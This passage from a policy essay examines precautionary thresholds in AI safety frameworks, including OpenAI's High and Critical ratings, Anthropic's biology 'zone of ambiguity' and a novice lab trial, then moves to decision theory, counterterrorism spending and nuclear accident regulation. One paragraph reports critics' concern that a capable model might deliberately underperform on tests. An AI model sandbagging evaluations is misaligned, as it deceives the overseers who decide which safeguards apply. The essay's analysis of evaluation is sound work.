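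*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. A more sceptical blog post, *ChatGPT Agent*, pointed out that ChatGPT Agent performed much like o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so the two systems ended up on opposite sides of the threshold despite fairly similar scores. A few weeks later, Wallace and colleagues cited o3's rating as a reason for reassurance about gpt-oss.

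OpenAI can defend rating ChatGPT agent High and gpt-oss lower, because SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent's ability to combine many sources gave it some new capabilities that would be useful to a malicious actor. But a High rating also had different consequences for the two models. OpenAI could put filters around ChatGPT agent, whereas it could not have kept them on gpt-oss after publishing the weights. There is no evidence that this influenced the decision. Still, the two cases show that "cannot rule out" leaves room for judgement near the boundary, and that a company has more reason to find a capability absent when the required safeguard would prevent a release altogether.

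### What novices did in a real laboratory

The most direct evidence about novices came later, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they worked for eight weeks on harmless tasks that resembled the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

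The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The models included Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from August, both of which their developers had placed under precautionary safeguards.

The result is evidence against the idea that these models made laboratory work easy for beginners, but it does not show that the models gave no help. With only nine successes in total, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6 times. The researchers designed the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

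Other findings suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and higher completion rates for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, once they knew how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

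Models that beat experts on written tests may have helped so little partly because text answers don't show how to handle equipment the way a video does. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Beginners also may not know enough to notice wrong answers, which the models often gave on one task. On the one task where the researchers could check whether using the models more improved results, it did not.

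Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, because later models are better and people may become more skilled at using them. Compared with a real attempt, participants had the advantage of a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, but they had only eight weeks of four-hour sessions. The threshold in the Carnegie Endowment primer is a chance of more than 10 per cent that a novice succeeds within six months. The trial's figure of 5.2 per cent is below that, but the two measures are too different for the trial to show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

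A planner would start from the estimate of 1.4 for the likely effect of mid-2025 models, or might use 2.6 as a cautious figure. A planner cannot infer from either number what a model released a year later can do.

### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. By its account, they passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high, and nobody had a sharper one.

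Anthropic had looked for better evidence, partly by supporting a large laboratory trial, but found the results ambiguous too. Such studies are also slow, and more powerful models come out before they finish. The trial by Hong and colleagues ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. A reassuring result can therefore come too late to justify leaving safeguards off the current model.

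A quick test can trigger safeguards within days, but the evidence needed to lift them takes months to gather, and by then few people still use the model it applies to. Requirements may therefore stay in place even if every decision was reasonable and nobody intended them to be hard to reverse. Trials of old models could still help if researchers used them to learn how test scores relate to the help a model gives in practice. Researchers could then interpret a new model's scores without repeating the whole trial, although the relationship might change as models improve.

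Anthropic could impose safeguards on itself while unsure whether a model had a dangerous capability, but it found that this uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. It later cited this as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy.

### Precaution in cybersecurity

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced weaknesses, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test for each skill, with a "canary threshold" that serves as an early warning. A model must pass all three tests to count as High in cybersecurity capability, but passing them does not prove that it is High. For instance, the simulated networks had no defenders who might interrupt an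 attack.

Earlier models had missed at least one threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but predicted that a model would reach High soon. The next version, GPT-5.2-Codex, also stayed below High because it was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests in February 2026. OpenAI said it could not rule out High capability and activated the safeguards, again without definitive evidence.

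The last two models scored similarly on some tests. They did equally well at finding and exploiting weaknesses. On consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent and its predecessor 87 per cent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three more successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI also considered other evidence, but when the pass mark is fixed, a slightly higher score can lead to much greater obligations.

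Precautionary ratings are easy to mistake for findings. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, while the company's own announcement said the evidence was not definitive. An outside evaluation fit the cautious wording better. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that the model did well on narrow, clearly defined tasks but completed none of the scenarios in a benchmark of longer attacks, which is evidence against its being able to automate whole operations. But a model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses, and Irregular did see a notable improvement there.

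On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold.

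On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI said that Astra did reach the Critical level. The model had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that it might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed weaknesses. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, and found and used two previously unknown weaknesses while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model at the Critical level.

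This evidence is much stronger than a passed canary test, because the model carried out the dangerous task itself. It still leaves some room for inference, since one route to Critical requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems and the announcement describes successes against only a few. The evidence also comes from OpenAI. Still, Astra is the clearest case in which a rating based on demonstrated capability replaced a precautionary one. The caution also had a downside for users, since OpenAI expected its safety checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including work on defence.

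The contrast with biology is probably due largely to what testers can safely try. They can give a model a real browser on an isolated computer and see whether it breaks in, but they cannot ask a novice to make a dangerous pathogen. In biology they must use harmless substitutes and argue about how well these match the real task. Precautionary safeguards are therefore likely to remain provisional for longer in biology, even if the companies are equally willing to revise them in both fields.

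### Do the frameworks trust their tests too much?

Other critics worry that companies miss real dangers. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that frameworks often treat test results as the most a model can do, when they show only the least. They wrote as individuals in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The three also argue that a company can test only for the dangers it has thought of, and that a capable model might deliberately do badly on tests. They reviewed five frameworks in 2025 and found no process for estimating the chance that a test had missed something.

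That omission can change a decision. If testers using the sharp test drew the capability out of only half the models that have it, instead of 95 per cent, a model that failed the test would have a 5.8 per cent chance of being capable. That is above the 5 per cent limit, so it would need safeguards, but a developer who still believed the 95 per cent figure would release it without them.

The precautionary activations partly answer this criticism. Collman and colleagues wrote before any of them, and credited Anthropic with acknowledging that it could not fully trust its tests. They reviewed OpenAI's 2023 framework, which the company replaced in April 2025. Since then OpenAI has openly described test results as lower bounds and acted on doubts about several models. But precaution helps only with models that come close enough to a threshold to cause concern, not with a model that scores low because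 the testers missed something.

A second reply is that nobody has the data to estimate these risks honestly. Collman and colleagues say that a guess is still worth publishing because others can then challenge it, and they note that NASA publishes estimates of catastrophic failure. They ask whether "cannot rule out" means any chance above zero or some definite level of confidence. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found no clear link between the thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks and specific tests. It also found that Elon Musk's company xAI had set a numerical limit of fewer than one answer in 20 to restricted biology and chemistry questions, but had not tied it to any particular path to harm.

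A number is therefore useful only with an explanation of what it measures. There is still a good case for publishing even a rough one. In the worked example, the developer would announce that it "cannot rule out" the capability whether its estimate was 15 or 51 per cent. An outsider who saw only the announcement could not tell which it was, or notice if the developer began acting at 2 per cent the following year.

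A third reply is that tests can also overstate danger. Hong and colleagues suggest that strong scores on written questions may exaggerate how much a model helps beginners in a laboratory. This is compatible with the criticism from Collman and colleagues, because a test can underestimate what a model could do with better prompting and still overestimate what a novice would achieve with it. A threshold based on help to novices depends on both estimates, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

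Painter proposes more scrutiny from outside researchers with the technical skill to judge whether a company's tests support its claims. He also expects developers to rely less on showing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities and more on showing that their controls work. They would then no longer have to prove that a capability is absent, but they would have to show that the controls can withstand whatever attacker they have assumed.

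## When is it reasonable to plan for the worst case rather than the likely one?

Decision theorists have two basic rules for deciding how much to spend on guarding against dangers of unknown probability. Under expected-loss reasoning, a planner multiplies each possible loss by its probability, adds up the results, and buys a safeguard if it lowers the total by more than it costs. Under maximin, the planner ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

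Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and completely prevents a loss of 1,000. The expected loss exceeds the safeguard's cost only if the loss is more than 1 per cent likely. At 3 per cent, a planner spends 10 to avoid an expected loss of 30, but at 0.1 per cent the expected loss is only 1. A planner who follows maximin compares losing 10 with losing 1,000, and so buys the safeguard at any probability, even one in a billion, and would still buy it at a price of 999.

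Now someone imagines a loss of 10,000, with a chance of one in 2,000, and offers a second safeguard for another 10. The expected loss is 5, so under the first rule the planner declines. Under maximin the planner buys again, because the second safeguard removes the new worst outcome. The same happens with a loss of 100,000 at a chance of one in 100,000, where the expected loss is only 1. Each new danger is less likely than the last, but maximin doesn't use probabilities, so the planner has no reason to stop buying as long as someone can imagine a larger loss and sell protection against it.

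Maximin gives an even stranger result if nothing can prevent the loss of 10,000. The worst outcome is then a loss of 10,000 without the first safeguard and 10,010 with it, so a strict follower of maximin would give up protection against the smaller loss as well. Most planners would keep the safeguard, so they are not really using maximin.

### When nobody knows the odds

The usual defence of maximin applies when probabilities are missing. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put a probability on each outcome, from uncertainty, where they know what might happen but not how likely it is. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense under uncertainty only in special circumstances. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out his three conditions:

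- the chooser cannot estimate the probabilities, or has good reason to doubt any estimate;
- the chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Gardiner (2004), a philosopher who writes about climate change, used Rawls's conditions to defend the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious threat before science has fully established it. Critics call the principle vacuous, extreme and irrational. Gardiner replies that it avoids these objections if people apply it only where the conditions hold, and that many critics are really arguing that a particular case doesn't meet them.

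He later gave an example, which Sunstein quotes. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should choose B, because an extra $50 is not worth the possibility of getting shot. Sunstein adds that A might be better if the chance of the $100 were 99.99999 per cent.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Gardiner's later version adds a fourth condition that the outcomes must be realistic, so that only credible threats count. The second and fourth conditions supply the limits that maximin lacks. The second limits how much a planner gives up, since a planner may care little about losing 10 but will care a great deal about losing 900. The fourth limits which losses the planner has to consider.

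Gardiner argues that climate change plausibly meets Rawls's conditions. Some possible outcomes are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probability of abrupt changes. Estimates put the cost of stabilising emissions at about 2 per cent of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling calculated that a permanent loss of this size would delay the doubling of US income per person from 2060 to 2062. People might reasonably care little about a two-year delay compared with a catastrophe.

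The fourth condition is the weakest, because calling a threat credible seems to mean that it isn't too unlikely, yet under the first condition nobody knows how likely it is. The philosopher David Resnik tries to separate credibility from likelihood by counting a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or a good analogy, even if people think it almost certainly won't happen. But an inventive planner could find such arguments for a very long list of threats, so this test would do little to stop requirements from growing.

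People often know a probability roughly, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. He recommends break-even analysis for such cases. In the worked example, the safeguard breaks even when the chance of the loss is 1 per cent. The planner should buy it if experts agree only that the chance is between 2 and 20 per cent, but not if they agree that it is between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. The experts' uncertainty affects the decision only when their range includes 1 per cent.

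In that case a cautious planner can assume the highest probability in the range. This is a form of Γ-maximin, which *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) lists among conservative choice rules. The planner still assumes the worst, but about the probability rather than the outcome, so there is a limit to what a safeguard is worth. If the chance of losing 10,000 is at most one in 2,000, the expected loss is at most 5, and a safeguard costing 10 isn't worth buying.

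Extra caution can also make sense when the odds are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that giving worse outcomes more weight, even when the probabilities are precise, supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. A planner can then give the worst case extra weight without planning for it alone. If a safeguard costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 1,000, a planner who gives that loss triple weight would buy the safeguard at any probability above a third of 1 per cent, but not at one in a billion.

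Some philosophers doubt that any single rule can settle when to plan for the worst case. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that a handful of different practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his principle does. This may well describe how careful people behave, but a regulator who has to justify a requirement to the company paying for it needs a test that both can apply.

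### When extreme losses dominate the sum

Expected-loss reasoning stops justifying stricter safeguards only if, as scenarios become more severe, their probabilities fall faster than their losses grow. The invented figures below illustrate both possibilities.

| Possible loss | Chance, falling quickly | Expected loss | Chance, falling slowly | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 2% | 20 |
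| 10,000 | 0.05% | 5 | 0.4% | 40 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 | 0.08% | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001% | 0.1 | 0.016% | 160 |

When the chance falls quickly, the expected losses add up to about 26, and adding even larger catastrophes hardly changes the total. When it falls slowly, each row adds twice as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. If each loss is ten times the last, as in this table, the total levels off only when each loss is also less than a tenth as likely as the last.

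A distribution has a fat tail when the chance of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get more extreme. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance can produce one. Suppose damages follow a bell curve, but scientists must estimate its width from limited data. The true curve may be wider than their estimate. When they allow for all the widths that fit the data, extreme damage becomes much more likely than the best estimate alone implies. More data helps, but rare events provide very little of it. Weitzman's main example was climate change, because scientists can't yet put narrow limits on the total damage.

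This matters partly because economists give less weight to future losses, a practice called discounting. Gardiner repeats a calculation that, at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, losing all the real estate in Denmark, worth about $238 billion, in 500 years counts as a loss of $6 today. Weitzman concluded that uncertainty about the extremes can easily matter more than discounting.

Weitzman's dismal theorem describes the limiting case, in which the expected value does not exist and ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no answer. Nordhaus (2010), an economist who built a well-known model of climate costs, notes that the result depends on both fat tails and strong risk aversion, meaning that people value each lost dollar far more as they approach destitution.

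One reply is that losses have a limit, because a society cannot lose more than everything it has. That makes the total finite, but the total may then depend mostly on where the limit is. In the slowly falling column, the total is 300 if the largest possible loss is 1,000,000, and two more rows would raise the total to 1,260.

Weitzman's argument is a better reason for worst-case planning than maximin, because it gives weight to extreme outcomes while still accounting for their probabilities. But it requires some reason to think that the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its severity increases. If a planner assumes such a fat tail for every imaginable danger without evidence, requirements can grow without limit under expected-loss reasoning, as they can under maximin.

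### Precautions have worst cases too

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that the strongest form of the principle is "literally paralyzing". Every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids all of them.

The same problem affects maximin. Suppose the safeguard in the worked example could cause a loss of 2,000. The worst possible loss is now 2,010 with the safeguard and 1,000 without it, so the planner must reject the safeguard, however unlikely the side effect is. Imagining a bad enough side effect is therefore enough to reverse the decision.

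Precautions can cause deaths as well as expense. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* attributes 2,300 deaths up to the end of 2003 to fear of flying and the inconvenience of extra passenger screening, presumably because some people drove instead. For comparison, the attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. The estimate doesn't separate the deaths due to screening from those due to fear.

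Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein is attacking a version few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall and Daniel Steel respond that most versions apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. For example, regulators often waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by then it was too late to prevent severe harm.

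This reply succeeds against the charge of paralysis. But to say that one danger is greater than the other, planners have to compare both, including roughly how likely each is. Defenders of precaution can therefore answer Sunstein only by giving up the claim that the worst case alone is enough to decide what to do.

In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to pay to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, and gives spending against terrorism as an example. His essay *Maximin* argues that planning for the worst case would generally reduce well-being if regulators adopted it as a rule, but that it is attractive in some conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. Even then, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same precautions.

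Sunstein discusses AI in his 2024 article. Some people believe that it creates a risk of catastrophe, even human extinction, and that nobody can assign a probability to that risk. If so, maximin might justify strong precautions. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case can also eliminate very large benefits, or "miracles". If a use of AI would cost $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake whatever the probabilities. But if the harm could be anything from zero to extinction, and the benefits anything from zero to trillions of dollars, he concludes that break-even analysis can't settle the question.

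Gardiner's second condition helps distinguish a ban from a modest filter. People may care a great deal about the benefits they would lose under a ban, which makes maximin hard to justify. They lose much less when a filter occasionally blocks a legitimate request, so the filter can be justified even when the danger is much more doubtful.

### How many attacks would justify the spending?

In *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) tested worst-case planning using US spending on domestic security. In the decade after September 2001, the United States increased this spending by more than $1 trillion, counting opportunity costs but not the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Mueller and Stewart asked what the increase would have to achieve to be worth the money.

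*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) uses what it calls a back-of-the-envelope approach, which needs only four quantities: the chance of a successful attack, the loss it would cause, the share of the risk that a security measure removes, and the measure's cost. The measure is worth its cost if the first three multiplied together exceed the fourth. For example, a measure that costs 10 and removes all the risk of losing 1,000 is worth it if the chance of a successful attack is above 1 per cent, or above 2 per cent if the measure removes only half the risk.

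The calculation can also be run backwards to find how many attacks a measure must prevent to justify its cost. Even on assumptions that favoured it, the extra American spending would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, each like the failed 2010 car bombing of Times Square but successful.

*Countering Terrorism in the United States* (Cato Institute, 2017) later reached a similar result for deaths alone. If a saved life is worth $15 million, the $72 billion that the federal government spent in 2016 would have had to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to justify its cost. Islamist extremists had killed about seven people a year in the United States since 2001, but those people died despite the security measures, which may have saved others. The figures also leave out economic damage.

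One objection is that ordinary attacks are the wrong benchmark, because one nuclear explosion in Manhattan could do more harm than thousands of car bombs, and a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. Mueller and Stewart acknowledge that a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss is hard to use in a decision, but they don't think this discredits the method. They add that officials talk about nuclear attacks while spending most of the money on guarding against much smaller ones. The worst case may justify a large budget, but not for measures that would do nothing to prevent it.

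Risk scores can also give the worst case too much weight if they add likelihood to severity instead of multiplying the two. According to the researchers, the Department of Homeland Security often scored a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack out of 80, scored the likelihood out of 20, and added the two scores. A vulnerable and important target that nobody would ever attack could then get 80 points, while a less important one that somebody was certain to attack might get 60. Multiplying the scores would give the first target zero.

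Officials can also make the opposite mistake. *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2012) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission left terrorist attacks out of its environmental reviews because it could not quantify the risk. In practice, that treated an unknown probability as zero. Break-even analysis avoids both mistakes because reviewers can calculate how likely an attack would have to be to justify a safeguard's cost, then debate whether it could be that likely.

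### When attackers choose the weakest point

Mueller and Stewart argue that the risk of terrorism can be measured, because decades of records show how often terrorists attack and how much damage they do. Insurers also have strong financial reasons to understand it. But attackers, unlike storms, may study a site's defences and choose the easiest way in. Past attacks therefore depend partly on past defences, and may be a poor guide once those defences change.

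A hypothetical site faces one break-in attempt a year. Nine of the last ten intruders used the front entrance, where 40 per cent of attempts succeed. The other used the back, where 30 per cent succeed. A successful break-in costs 1,000, and extra protection at either entrance halves the chance of success there.

| Extra protection | Expected yearly loss if intruders keep their old habits | Expected yearly loss if they choose the easier entrance |
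|---|---|---|
| None | 390 | 400 |
| Front only | 210 | 300 |
| Back only | 375 | 400 |
| Both | 195 | 200 |

If each upgrade costs 50 a year, a planner who relies on the record will upgrade the front, expecting to save 180, but not the back, expecting that to save only another 15. If intruders adapt, upgrading the front saves only 100 because they move to the back, and upgrading the back as well saves another 100. The planner therefore overestimates the value of the first upgrade and misses most of the value of the second.

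Against an opponent like this, the worst case is a reasonable prediction of what they will do. Maximin is also the standard solution for a game in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Real attackers fit this model only partly, because they may not know which entrance is weaker or may want something other than maximum damage. They may also attack a different site instead, in which case the protection helps its owner more than it helps society.

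But a planner can't infer how many attackers there are, or how skilled they are, from their freedom to choose among entrances. The table assumes one attempt a year and fixed chances of success. A planner who also assumes constant attempts by the most skilled attacker imaginable is using maximin again, with no point at which to stop adding safeguards. Break-even analysis still works if the planner assumes the worst only about which entrance the attackers will use. The two upgrades together cost 100 a year and save 200 per attempt, so they are worth buying if the planner expects at least one attempt every two years.

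## How did nuclear regulators choose the accidents a reactor must survive?

When the United States opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, its regulators could not use expected-loss reasoning, because few power reactors had ever run and nobody knew how often they would fail. They could not use maximin either, because planning for the worst imaginable accident would have meant building reactors hundreds of miles from any town, where utilities didn't want them.

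The main danger is fission products, the radioactive remains of split uranium atoms, which build up in the fuel and can escape if it melts. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, at first relied heavily on distance to protect the public. In the late 1940s its safety advisers assumed that half of a reactor's fission products would drift away in a cloud, and called for an empty zone around each reactor with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of its heat output in kilowatts. A 10-megawatt reactor needed a one-mile radius. A plant generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity, which takes about 3,000 megawatts of heat, would have needed 17 miles, or roughly 900 square miles of empty land.

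Engineers developed an alternative to distance, the containment building, which is a strong and nearly airtight shell around the reactor. General Electric put one around a reactor at West Milton, New York, in the early 1950s, and almost all later American power reactors had one. But before regulators could decide how much distance a building could replace, they had to decide what accident it had to contain.

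### The maximum credible accident

At first, each company described the worst accident it considered credible and calculated how much radiation the neighbours would receive. According to *10 CFR 2.802 Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019), AEC officials complained in 1959 that these estimates varied widely, partly because engineers judged the consequences differently. Parillo was a government reactor engineer but submitted the petition as an individual. Applicants were unhappy too, including officials in Jamestown, New York, who protested that the AEC had turned down their site under requirements that hadn't existed when they first discussed it.

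In 1960 AEC staff and advisers agreed to define the maximum credible accident as the one caused by whichever single equipment failure or operating error would release the most radioactive material. For reactors cooled by ordinary water, they chose the complete break of a large cooling pipe. The water would flash into steam, the fuel would melt, and about 16 per cent of the fission products would enter the containment building. The building would stay intact but leak 0.1 per cent of its contents a day.

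This definition excluded two unrelated failures at the same time and any accident that broke the containment. It wasn't based on a calculated probability. In its *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962), the Atomic Energy Commission told applicants to assume an accident with hazards "not exceeded by those from any accident considered credible", but didn't say how unlikely an accident had to be to no longer count as credible. In 1958, one of the AEC's advisers had pointed out that they always assumed this accident would happen but had never discussed how likely it was.

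The limit also depended on what engineers could build. *Design Basis Accidents* (2009), a teaching chapter co-written by Snell, explains that very few reactors could survive a sudden rupture of the pressure vessel, the thick steel container around the core. The designers of one Russian heating reactor put a second vessel around the first, but this is too expensive for large power reactors. Engineers instead try to show that the chance of a rupture is below one in a million a year and, in some analyses, around one in 100 million. Nobody can check such figures against experience, so the chapter advises scepticism.

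History also influenced which accidents regulators chose. After a Canadian research reactor was damaged in 1952, partly because of its complicated shutdown system, Canadian regulators required designers to assume that a shutdown system would fail completely in every accident. Canada's CANDU power reactors eventually got two independent shutdown systems, whereas American-type water-cooled reactors generally have one fast system. The two countries' requirements differed largely because of the 1952 accident, although the damaged reactor had a quite different shutdown system.

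Under the 1962 rule, an applicant calculated the radiation dose from the assumed accident and set the site's boundaries accordingly. A person at the edge of the empty zone for the first two hours could receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. The whole-body limit was the once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers at the time. Parillo calls the thyroid limit somewhat arbitrary.

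The AEC acknowledged that accidents worse than its cut-off were conceivable, though highly improbable, so it required additional distance from towns of more than about 25,000 people. In a 1961 draft, it had stated the aim more bluntly, writing that even in an accident not normally considered credible, the number of people killed "should not be catastrophic". Several commenters objected to the wording, and the AEC dropped the sentence from the final rule but kept the distance requirement.

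Regulators now use the term "design basis accident", which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *No Undue Risk* defines as a postulated accident that a plant must withstand without losing the safety systems needed to protect the public. A beyond-design-basis accident is possible, but designers judged it too unlikely to consider fully.

### The worst case that set no design requirement

The AEC had already commissioned a much more severe scenario for a different purpose. In 1956, while Congress was considering government insurance for nuclear accidents, Senator Clinton Anderson asked how much damage such an accident could do. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in March 1957 with a report known as WASH-740.

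The researchers imagined a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts about 30 miles from a major city. In their worst case, half of all its fission products escaped into the air. Depending on the weather and the size of the particles, the accident would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and cause between $500,000 and about $7 billion in property damage. They generally chose pessimistic values where they were unsure, but noted that an extreme combination of conditions could do more damage.

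| | Maximum credible accident (1960 assumptions) | Worst case in WASH-740 |
|---|---|---|
| Containment building | Holds, with a slow leak | Doesn't prevent a massive release |
| Share of fission products that reaches the outside air | About 0.001% in the first two hours | 50% |
| Main use | Judging sites and designs | Debating insurance |

The 0.001 per cent figure assumes that 16 per cent of the fission products enter the building and then leak out for two hours at 0.1 per cent a day, ignoring radioactive decay. The WASH-740 release is nearly 40,000 times as large. Almost all of that difference arises because the smaller figure assumes that the containment holds.

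The Brookhaven team also asked experts how likely such a release was. Some refused to guess. The others agreed that the risk was low, but their estimates differed by a factor of 10,000, from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. The report warned that these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". With 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, they imply anything from three deaths a year across the country to one every 3,300 years.

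No regulator required a reactor to survive the worst case in WASH-740. Congress used the report in the debate over the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congressman Chet Holifield, who opposed the bill, cited it as evidence that the government could face liabilities of several billion dollars. The Act added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million available from private insurers. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), Anderson chose the $500 million rather arbitrarily, because he didn't want to give the industry a blank cheque. The combined $560 million was 8 per cent of the highest damage estimate in WASH-740.

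*Design Basis Accidents* calls WASH-740 misleading. It argues by analogy that a backyard swimming pool holds enough water to drown hundreds of people, but nothing could deliver the right amount to each of them. It also notes that even the 1986 Chernobyl disaster caused no prompt deaths outside the plant, though that count leaves out later cancers. These are good reasons not to treat WASH-740's 3,400 deaths as a forecast. They matter less when the report is used to set an insurance limit, because insurers need to know how large a loss could be even if it is very unlikely.

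### How larger reactors undermined the containment assumption

The maximum credible accident was useful for planning only while engineers could trust the containment building, and they lost that trust in the 1960s as reactors grew. Operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less, but between 1963 and 1969 the AEC issued construction permits for 28 plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts.

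A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because its fission products continue to decay. Larger cores produce more of this heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. If a large pipe broke and the emergency cooling also failed, the fuel could melt through the pressure vessel and then through the building's concrete floor. Engineers called this the "China syndrome" because the fuel would be moving down through the earth, as if toward China. Molten fuel might also break the building by causing a steam or chemical explosion.

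In October 1967 an AEC task force led by William Ergen, a reactor safety expert, reported that a meltdown was improbable but that containment might not hold if emergency cooling failed. Containment could therefore no longer be counted on as a separate layer of protection. As an invented example, if emergency cooling fails in one pipe break in 100 and containment independently fails in one in 100, both fail in one pipe break in 10,000. But if a molten core always breaches containment, every cooling failure leads to a large release, so the rate is one pipe break in 100.

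Protecting the public from a large release now depended heavily on emergency cooling, and the AEC had little evidence that it would work. Plans for a test reactor in Idaho dated from the early 1960s, but poor management, a design change and a lack of money had delayed it. The AEC had also diverted funds to fast breeder reactors, which it hoped would provide almost unlimited energy.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. High steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests didn't prove that emergency cooling would fail in a real reactor.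 But engineers had not predicted the result, which cast doubt on their calculations.

According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC tried to settle the matter quickly and quietly, even withholding the results from its congressional oversight committee. In June 1971 it issued interim requirements that in effect limited how much heat reactors could generate, which forced some plants to reduce their power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, called the requirements vague and meaningless, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. Public hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts.

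The final rule of 1973 was strict enough that some manufacturers made significant changes to their fuel assemblies, and one utility closed an older plant rather than modify it. Most of this looks like tracking, because a cooling failure had become more dangerous and a test had given a worrying result. The AEC damaged its credibility mainly by hiding the evidence that justified its stricter demands. Partly because of the dispute, Congress split up the AEC, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its regulatory work in January 1975.

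### From one accident to many

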